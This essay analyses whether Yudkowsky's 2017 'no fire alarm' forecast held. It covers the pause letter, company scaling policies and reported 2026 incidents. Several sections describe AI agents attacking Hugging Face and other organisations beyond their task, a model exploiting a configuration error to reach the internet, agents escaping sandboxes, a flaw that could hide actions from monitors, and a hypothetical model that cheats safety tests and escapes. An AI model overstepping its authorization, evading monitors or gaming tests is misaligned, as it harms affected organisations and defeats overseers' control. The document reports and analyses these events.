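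American officials described the danger accurately in 2023, but the next administration decided that falling behind China mattered more, so the main problem was not a failure to understand. Voters can replace the people in charge, which Yudkowsky's law does not account for because it treats a government as one body whose incompetence carries over from one crisis to the next. A change of administration ended Biden's order, and it also brought back restrictions on gain-of-function research. If AGI takes longer than one presidency to arrive, a new administration could undo even a good response to a warning before then.

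By the standard used here, the incidents of July 2026 set a new deadline of about the summer of 2028 for Congress to bind frontier developers by statute. A new president would find a statute much harder to undo than an executive order.

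## Did AI companies slow down?

Governments left most of the restraint to the companies, and in 2023 no leading laboratory announced the six-month halt to training its largest models that the pause letter's signatories had asked for. In the second half of 2026, in the months after OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times, for between eleven days and about six weeks.

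### Six months without a pause

The six-month pause would have ended on 22 September 2023, counting from the letter's date. Soon afterwards, Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to "a firing gun", because AI companies had sped up and Meta and Amazon had moved resources into the race. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and a week later Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download and modify.

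Neither model was more powerful than GPT-4, so the signatories had not asked anyone to stop training them. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, though he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. By November, he was telling the Financial Times that the company was working on GPT-5. The clearest case of what the signatories wanted to prevent was Google's training of Gemini, which it announced in May. In December, Google claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

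Elon Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter he signed. He announced it publicly in July. That month he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a good one. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November. Musk may have wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, or he may have sincerely favored a pause but expected everyone else to carry on. Emad Mostaque, another signatory, released Stability AI's language models in April, but they were far smaller than GPT-4.

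When the six months ended, Tegmark blamed the competition to build stronger AI, calling it "a race to the bottom", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. He still considered the letter a success. He told Albergotti that companies were driving at full speed through fog towards a cliff because there was a lot of money just off the edge, and that many of the drivers hoped to gain enough power when they got there to stop the ones behind them. Gary Marcus, who signed the letter but did not write it, wrote in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that governments were paying far more attention to AI but most other things had not changed.

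Spending has grown greatly since then. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months, or about $330 million every six months, to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reported in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for 27% of this. The remaining $6.5 billion, which covered training, research and free users, is about 20 times the rate planned in 2023. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the plan was for one model and the later figure covers more of the business.

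Companies also issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. The technology companies that run the largest data centres issued $279 billion of it, over two and a half times their total for all of 2025. A company that has borrowed to build data centres needs to keep them in use, so a long halt would probably cost far more now than in 2023.

### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

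On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months were up, Anthropic published roughly the kind of advance rule that Katja Grace had suggested for AI companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. If the tests showed, for example, that the model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, Anthropic promised to pause unless it had stronger safeguards ready.

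OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In the Seoul commitments of the same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies by the Paris summit in February 2025. By that spring, twelve companies had done so. Musk's xAI published only a draft in time, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

These policies had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level at which a model gives serious help with biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

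But companies can change the rules they set for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Both changes make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do, even if the danger stays the same.

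OpenAI's framework has since produced the kind of signal it was designed for. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI also gives it the top rating, "critical", for hacking. The company responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters, and put the model on sale. Its rules allowed this, because they call for stronger safeguards at high ratings but do not forbid a release. Grace's alarm can work without anyone feeling brave, but the company only has to do what it decided on when it wrote the rule.

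### Competition and embarrassment

Competition is a better explanation than fear of looking foolish for why the companies run by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei kept training AI systems after all three had signed the extinction statement. An executive may be sure that the danger is real, know that his rivals agree, and be willing to say so publicly, yet still expect that if his company stops, another will build the same system a few months later.

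A simple model shows how this differs from embarrassment. Two companies each choose whether to pause. The invented scores below show how much one company likes each outcome, and its rival has the same preferences.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **The company continues** | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one point more by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by pausing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A fire alarm that made it common knowledge that AGI was near would not help these two companies. It might even raise the 4 that a company scores by continuing while its rival pauses, because the reward for building AGI first would seem closer.

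An alarm about danger might help more. If the company comes to believe that winning the race could kill everyone, including its own staff, its payoff for continuing while the rival pauses might fall from 4 to 2. Pausing together is then the best outcome. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing scores 3p on average, and continuing scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The company should therefore pause if p is above one half. Common knowledge does matter here, because each company needs to be confident that the other will pause. That confidence is hard to get when there are many companies. With seven rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all seven pause is only 48%.

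OpenAI complained of this lack of confidence in a statement on 30 November 2026. It said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, and that it had paused some work in September at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Any company would find it convenient to say this, but the model also predicts that a worried company would say it.

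Embarrassment goes away once people learn that others share their worry, but to overcome competition, companies need a way to check that their rivals have stopped, and usually a penalty for those that have not. They cannot easily arrange this among themselves. Amodei has noted that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and he told readers in November that only a law could ensure that most companies comply, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) recounts.

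Amodei also believes that competition can make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had made them choose it. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is plausible for practices that burden a company less than losing good recruits would, and Altman promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It is less plausible for a long halt, because a rival could gain months by continuing to work. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

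Companies can also use competition as an excuse. Tegmark told Albergotti that lobbyists exaggerated the threat from China to block regulation, and that China had in fact cracked down harder on its technology companies than America had. Competition also leaves companies some choice. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

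### Sydney and the meaning of a near miss

Even if letters could not overcome competition between AI companies, a frightening incident might slow them down. The public had already seen a minor incident before the pause letter. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and users discovered that it sometimes called itself Sydney. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened some other users. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and many people came to remember the episode as a joke.

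Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, was about this case. People call an incident a disaster if it does serious damage, so one they consider only a warning has done little harm, and anyone who thinks the danger is overblown can cite that as evidence. Gwern also expects early failures to look clumsy and even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill someone. The developer patches the fault and users get used to it, so the next failure of the same kind is no longer news. Someone who promises to worry once there is a warning shot has therefore said little about what evidence would convince them.

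During the Cold War, officers nearly launched nuclear weapons by mistake several times. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, while others conclude that the safeguards work, because nobody has bombed a city with a nuclear weapon since 1945. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because they had caused no harm.

Gwern's argument seems right about Sydney but is too pessimistic in general. Pilots and air traffic controllers routinely report near misses, and airlines learn from them. This works partly because the industry decided in advance how close two aircraft may come, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether a near miss took place. No such limit existed for chatbots in 2023.

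Some campaigners for a pause argue that incidents help only if people already understand the danger. One of them imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and decides to let thousands of intensive-care patients die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. These campaigners conclude that they should persuade people with existing evidence, because doing so also makes any later incident easier to understand.

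Even a large disaster might not persuade committed sceptics. In a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, sceptics who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1% expected to raise it only to 0.25% if a series of incidents killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage. They expected to raise it to 1% if evaluators found a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Perhaps the laboratory finding would worry them more than the deaths because they assumed that governments would respond strongly to the deaths and so reduce the remaining risk.

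Others think incidents are useful mainly to engineers. After an air crash, investigators work out in detail what failed, and manufacturers fix it. Governments and airlines already wanted aircraft to be safe, but they didn't know about that particular failure.

### What stopped after July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

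The two companies then stopped several kinds of work.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Late-stage training to prepare its newest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra went out to selected customers from 3 September |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September |
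| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | The start of initial training for its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

By mid-August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the industry already looked half paused. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), he compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He said the comparison was imperfect because no company had formally agreed to anything, whereas drivers who ignore a yellow flag are penalized.

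OpenAI's September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its closed-off test systems. They found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its controls and said that none of the routes would have let agents reach the internet easily while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

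Eleven days is very short for such a security overhaul, and outsiders cannot tell whether the repairs were enough. The episode best fits the engineers' view of incidents, because OpenAI treated the escape as a set of faults in its systems, looked for more and found them, and then resumed work.

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The Hugging Face agents had failed in a similar way, on a much larger scale, when they attacked targets outside their task. The cancellation therefore suggests that OpenAI had come to take this kind of fault more seriously. The delay lasted less than two months, and OpenAI then released a model that it said was more capable and cheaper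 to run.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because it did little damage. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says every leading company should act as if the incident had been its own.

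This is good evidence that an incident can prompt a change of course that the letters did not. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 without changing course, but he now cited an actual event as a reason to do so. However, he had been working on AI risk since 2016, so he was the kind of prepared reader the campaigners had in mind. The letters may also have helped to prepare other people for the incident, though nobody can measure how much. Because he gives two reasons, we don't know whether the incident would have been enough if progress had been slower.

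Amodei also defends his earlier position, writing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because laboratories would not have known what to do with the time. He says the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that today's models are a rich source of evidence about how alignment fails.

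He has a point about alignment research, but the pause letter's signatories wanted the six months for shared safety rules and outside checks, and work on those could begin without a more advanced model. In September 2026, Amodei was still proposing common standards for the industry, and his company had only just committed to letting outside evaluators work alongside its staff.

### Anthropic's six weeks

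On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said the delay was for security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the field before using it to improve later models.

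Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. The pause letter's signatories had asked every laboratory, not just one, to pause for more than four times as long. UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, argued that these moves make it more than a delay. That seems right, because the staff may keep working on safety after the training starts.

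The delay hardly changes the overall speed. METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic made no progress for the first six weeks of a year and then continued at the doubled speed, it would still achieve in that year what would have taken 92 weeks at the old speed, or 77% more than before. Amodei had himself written in September that progress would "still seem fast".

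Critics disagree about whether Amodei is doing too little or only pretending to do something. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would let research resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that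 AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. However, the post notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so something was probably postponed. Outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to confirm this.

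A slowdown could also benefit Anthropic's shareholders. Világgazdaság argues that it might improve profits, since nearly three quarters of Anthropic's spending on computing does not serve paying customers. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because funds that track a widely used share index had to buy the stock at the end of that day. Still, investors do not seem to have been alarmed. If restraint is also good for the share price, outsiders can learn less from it about how worried Anthropic is.

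The reaction does show that calling for a slowdown has become much less embarrassing. In 2023 Tegmark spoke of people who feared being called scaremongers. Three years later the head of a newly listed company told investors that his industry had to slow down, and his main rival published a similar appeal the same day. Amodei's stated reasons for not going further were China, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and fear of looking foolish was evidently not what stopped him.

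### OpenAI's search for a number

In OpenAI's appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also propose limits on how much smarter than people it may become, which are hard to reconcile with that aim. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

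They suggest using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and has promised to publish how its own figure changes over time, although competitors could learn from it.

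This is an attempt to give AI a number like the one physicists had for a chain reaction. It would also help with competition, because companies could more easily agree to stop at a number than at a vague level of danger. But physicists knew which value was dangerous, whereas nobody knows at what perplexity people would lose control of a model. Any limit would be a guess, and each company would have a reason to argue for one just beyond its next model.

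### Who believed the companies?

Many people did not take the July breach as a warning. One observer of Reddit discussions reported that users there would support almost any rule against data centres, but accused anyone who believed accounts of the Hugging Face incident of falling for AI marketing. Another observer said the incident was the first AI news their mother had ever heard of. Two members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". The observers' reports are only impressions, but Gwern would have predicted roughly this reaction, in which the same event alarmed some people and confirmed others' contempt for the industry.

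The suspicion that such warnings are marketing has some basis. Investors may hear "our model is dangerously capable" as praise, and the company keeps selling the model after saying so. In September, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the calls for restraint were a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". But marketing does not explain the breach itself well, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

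## Does the forecast depend on a sudden takeoff?

The 2017 forecast doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that AGI would arrive with hardly any visible progress beforehand, but he also argued that there would be no fire alarm even if the progress was plain to see. Some critics think he assumed there would be little visible progress, so they believe the forecast is undermined because the public has been able to watch AI improve for years and learned of the Hugging Face break-in within days.

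### Hiroshima and the basement

In the essay, Yudkowsky puts "a significant chunk of probability mass" on there being little sign of AGI outside a secret project "until Hiroshima". He does so because the scenario is simple, and every detail added to a story about the future is one more thing that could be false.

Yudkowsky had described a similar scenario in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team of programmers has deep new insights, combines them with what other scientists have published, and works in private until its AI is smart enough to rewrite its own program. The AI then improves itself far beyond human ability, within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

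If AGI arrives suddenly, with no warning signs, it is almost trivial that no alarm comes first. Experts would have nothing to agree about beforehand, and governments would have no shock to respond to. Yudkowsky also wouldn't need the bystander experiment, in which students stayed seated as a room filled with smoke, because there would be no signs for people to ignore.

The idea that AGI could be built in a basement looks less plausible now than it did in 2017. The leading AI projects of 2026 spend billions of dollars on computing and sell their systems to the public. One of these companies could still make a sudden final advance in secret, but only after years of public progress.

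### Plenty to see and no agreement

The essay also describes a scenario in which outsiders see a flood of alarming research papers. Yudkowsky expects no alarm even then, because nobody will know after each breakthrough how many more are needed, and because people will be nervous about acting before others do. Both reasons could hold over twenty years of steady progress. Steady progress makes agreement harder in one respect, because someone waiting for an obvious jump sees only models that are each a little better than the last.

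A slower takeoff also gives people more time to change their minds. One critic thinks the intuition behind the essay relies heavily on a takeoff too fast to leave much economic evidence. The critic argues that people judge which worries are sane by looking to those around them, so if AI spends years writing good code, outdoing graduate students at research and filling the internet with propaganda, public opinion will shift and individuals will shift with it. Yudkowsky uses the same social pressure to explain why people don't act. The critic was objecting to another writer's pessimism about how people would handle AGI. That writer replied that the pessimism required only bad decisions, which people make constantly even when they are paying attention.

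Some of what the critic listed had happened by late 2026, including AI that writes good code and wins olympiad medals. People did become more worried, but experts still disagreed about how near AGI was, with estimates ranging from "already here" to the middle of the century or later.

### A gradualist who doubts the alarm

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who warned in September 2026 of losing control of AI, has been the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes him as taking over that role from Hanson, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

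Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at roughly 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out systems that hide their abilities. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machines. He also expects AI to improve itself by doing ordinary research, and to get better at this gradually, without a crucial threshold. He thinks Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp jumps in ability is "probably wrong and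 clearly overconfident".

Yet the same post begins by listing points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky. One is that a strong consensus that catastrophically risky AI could exist soon probably won't form until such AI already poses a meaningful annual risk to humanity's survival. "There is not necessarily any 'fire alarm,'" he writes. He adds that the world might respond to a consensus in a totally unproductive way, and that people's minds turn to accidents that seem "more realistic and less sci fi".

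Christiano's agreement is good evidence that the forecast can hold without a sudden takeoff, because he rejects Yudkowsky's picture of how AI will develop and still doubts that an alarm will come. His claim is weaker, though, since "not necessarily" allows for an alarm that Yudkowsky ruled out with "Period." The gradual takeoff he expects is also fast. He thinks the world will probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months, and that AI might seize power in an abrupt coup. His agreement therefore doesn't support applying the forecast to thirty years of steady change.

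Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued directly about how much change people would see before superintelligence. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. Yudkowsky found this wording disingenuous, since people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from 2021. Christiano was measuring relative to the arrival of superintelligence. A slow takeoff puts more years of visible change before superintelligence, but people who expect one also tend to think superintelligence is further off. For someone deciding whether to wait for a sign, the number of years between the visible change and the danger matters more than how soon the change comes.

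Christiano may have become less of a gradualist since then, though the evidence is second-hand. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting disaster, reports a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a slow takeoff only a 40% chance by his own definition. Another commenter says that this definition differs greatly from what people used to mean by fast and slow, and that the scenario they had found "completely implausible" was an AI improving itself within days or months before anyone had seen anything comparable. A takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's definition even if AI had been in the headlines for a decade, because businesses could be so slow to adopt it that the economy skipped the four-year doubling.

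### Steady progress, sudden danger

A third possibility is that AI's abilities grow steadily while the danger appears suddenly. One commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* compares the danger to a function that stays at zero and then rises. Suppose x is an AI's ability minus the level at which it could start to escape its developers' control, and the danger equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. If x starts at −50 and rises by one each month, the danger stays at zero for 50 months and then starts to climb, although the AI is improving no faster than before.

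In the commenter's example, several models in a row seem harmless and pass their safety tests. The next model is only slightly more capable, but it cheats on the tests until the company starts using it internally, then tampers with the training of its successors and escapes. People watching these models would see growing evidence that AGI was near but hardly any evidence that it was dangerous. Someone who doubts the danger needs both kinds of evidence before acting.

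This version of the no-alarm argument fits gradual progress well, but it understates the warning signs that can appear before an AI could take over the world. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did harm long before any of them could have done so. How many warning signs people see also depends on how hard they look. Christiano argues that researchers can study how an AI might learn to look better behaved than it is without waiting for one that can get away with it.

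### What the alarm of 2023 implies about takeoff

In late 2023, during a LessWrong discussion of AI companies' own safety policies, a commenter who worked at OpenAI argued that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT. The commenter said they and others had predicted this mistake, and that the pessimists should draw larger lessons from it. The commenter suggested that the pessimists might have put too much trust in their own theories of how AI works, in fast takeoff, or in a high probability of doom.

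One of the pessimists replied that it "remains to be seen what the right level of pessimism was". They still thought that within a few years governments would likely do some useless things and some "actively catastrophically counter-productive" ones. But they conceded that the basic idea of an earlier post, evidently Yudkowsky's on fire alarms, had proved false, because events had alarmed a good number of people and changed the situation. They had also decided to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less where he didn't back it with a clearly stated model.

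Three years later, the measures governments have taken look more weak than catastrophic, so neither of them seems to have been fully right. Barnett made a similar argument to the OpenAI commenter's at greater length that autumn. He linked the essay to a wider view that AI would have few visible effects until the final moments.

How much should the alarm of 2023 have reduced someone's belief in a sudden takeoff? The numbers that follow are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose you start at 50% for a sudden takeoff and 50% for a gradual one. You think that broad alarm among experts at the GPT-4 stage had a 10% chance of happening if takeoff will be sudden and a 60% chance if it will be gradual. After seeing the alarm, your belief in a sudden takeoff should be

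0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

If you replace the 10% with 30%, the belief falls from 50% to 33% instead of 14%. It is then still a serious worry, rather than a belief that has nearly collapsed. Nobody measured the number that makes this difference.

A defender of sudden takeoff would say that even 30% is too low. A sudden takeoff needs only the last stage to be fast, and companies could sell impressive chatbots for years before it. The defender could point out that sceptics become unnerved before the end in the flood of papers Yudkowsky described in 2017. If alarm at the GPT-4 stage was just as likely under either kind of takeoff, it should not change the probability of a sudden one.

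This reply is fair for some versions of sudden takeoff, but not for the basement scenario. Suppose you split the 50% equally between the basement scenario and a sudden jump after years of public progress.

| Picture of takeoff | Belief before | Chance of broad expert alarm at the GPT-4 stage | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secret project with little visible beforehand | 25% | 2% | 1% |
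| Years of public progress, then a sudden jump | 25% | 50% | 29% |
| Gradual throughout | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The probability of the basement scenario falls almost to zero, while the probability of a late jump rises slightly. Someone who had mainly expected the basement scenario should therefore have changed their mind a lot after 2023, while someone who had always expected a late jump had little reason to.

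It is hard to tell now which of these possibilities people expected. The commenter who found rapid self-improvement implausible complains that people now describe it as something their model merely didn't rule out. The commenter accepts that this may be true, but says they would have made bad predictions if they had deferred to what they understood Yudkowsky and MIRI to be saying. Another commenter answers that in a 2008 paper Yudkowsky said he was undecided about the speed of takeoff, and stressed the fastest plausible cases because people had to be able to survive them. Both descriptions could be accurate. A writer who keeps returning to the fastest case will lead many readers to think he expects it, and Yudkowsky did say in 2011 that he tended to visualise the basement.

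Treating GPT-4 and the experts' alarm as separate evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. GPT-4 was itself strong evidence against the basement scenario, because the public could use it. After accounting for that, the experts' alarm mostly shows how people react to visible progress. This helps predict what governments and scientists will do next, but it is only weak further evidence about how fast AI will improve as it approaches AGI.

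Neither the 14% figure nor the 33% figure is enough to settle claim 1, which is about an agreed sign that AGI is near. Suppose such a sign has a 2% chance of appearing before AGI if takeoff will be sudden and a 20% chance if it will be gradual. If sudden and gradual takeoff are equally likely, the overall chance of a sign is 11%. Lowering the probability of a sudden takeoff to 33% raises the chance of a sign to 14%, and lowering that probability to 14% raises the chance to 17%. You would expect an agreed sign only if you thought gradual progress usually produces one, but the experts who became alarmed in 2023 did not agree on a date for AGI.

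### AGI as the alarm

The speed of takeoff has more effect on how much the forecast matters. Yudkowsky predicted no fire alarm "that is not an actual running AGI", so AGI itself could still be the alarm. That alarm would be useless in a sudden takeoff, because AI far beyond human ability would follow within days or months. In a gradual takeoff, AI about as good as people at most jobs might exist for several years first, and a critic of Yudkowsky's more recent arguments suggests that it could serve as a fire alarm for superintelligence. Safety researchers would also have capable AI to help them during those years. Even if Yudkowsky's forecast were entirely correct, people who had waited for AGI would then have lost valuable time but could still act.

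This would work only if people could agree that AGI had arrived, and by October 2026 researchers were already divided over that.

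## Did 2023 prove the forecast wrong?

In 2023, some people who follow AI risk closely decided that the forecast had been wrong. That April, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% were in favour when the question mentioned the pause letter, compared with 58% when it didn't. In a discussion of these polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member wrote, "Looks to me like Yudkowsky was wrong and there was a fire alarm." The writer added that in 2017 they would never have predicted that AI risk would become so mainstream.

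Another member replied that the concern might last only about a year, and that if dangerous AGI then arrived two to four years later, people would dismiss the danger as a stale problem from 2023. Someone else noticed that public worry about COVID-19 had fallen much faster than the danger, and guessed that worry about AI would spike at times instead of growing in proportion to the threat. That guess has been the most accurate so far, since attention faded in 2024 and 2025 and came back after the Hugging Face break-in.

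### Barnett's "inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett made the fullest case against the forecast in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). Barnett, the forecaster who had conceded his bet on AI milestones that March, published the essay on 1 November, two days after Biden signed his executive order.

He argued that many people who worried about AI had assumed an "inattentive humanity", which would ignore the danger or do little about it unless a small group of specialists intervened. One of his examples was a story by Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher. In the story, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, but the public forgets such incidents as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, another writer on the forum, had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect one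 to lead to many more, but would be much more frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year.

Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. Biden's order, the Bletchley summit, the hearing in Congress and the two public warnings had all come while AI was fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He reasoned that if people reacted this strongly to weak systems, they would react more strongly to powerful ones. Because the reaction came soon after impressive new language models appeared, he inferred that the models had mainly prompted it, rather than any special push by effective altruists. He therefore expected governments to regulate AI by default, as they had regulated many earlier technologies.

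He quoted Yudkowsky's essay as a famous statement of the opposite view, and linked it to the idea of an AI built in a basement. His evidence was that governments and the public had started to pay attention. This is a stronger argument against the general assumption that they wouldn't than against the essay, because they can pay attention without the common knowledge that the forecast is about.

### Rules against deceptive AI

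Barnett also made a checkable prediction. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that governments would not adopt tests "robust to deceptive alignment". An AI is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training and testing only because it is waiting for a better chance to pursue other aims. Barnett disagreed, and gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. The regulations might require developers to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its weights to make it "drunk", or have a second model check its answers for lies.

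By December 2026 neither Congress nor California had adopted such a requirement. California's SB 53 comes fairly close, because developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but it does not require them to look for deception. Barnett's forecast has eight of its eleven years left, so the lack of a rule is only weak evidence against it. If the chance of such a rule was the same every year, his 60–90% estimate should have fallen to about 48–81%, or by less if he expected most of the regulation to come late.

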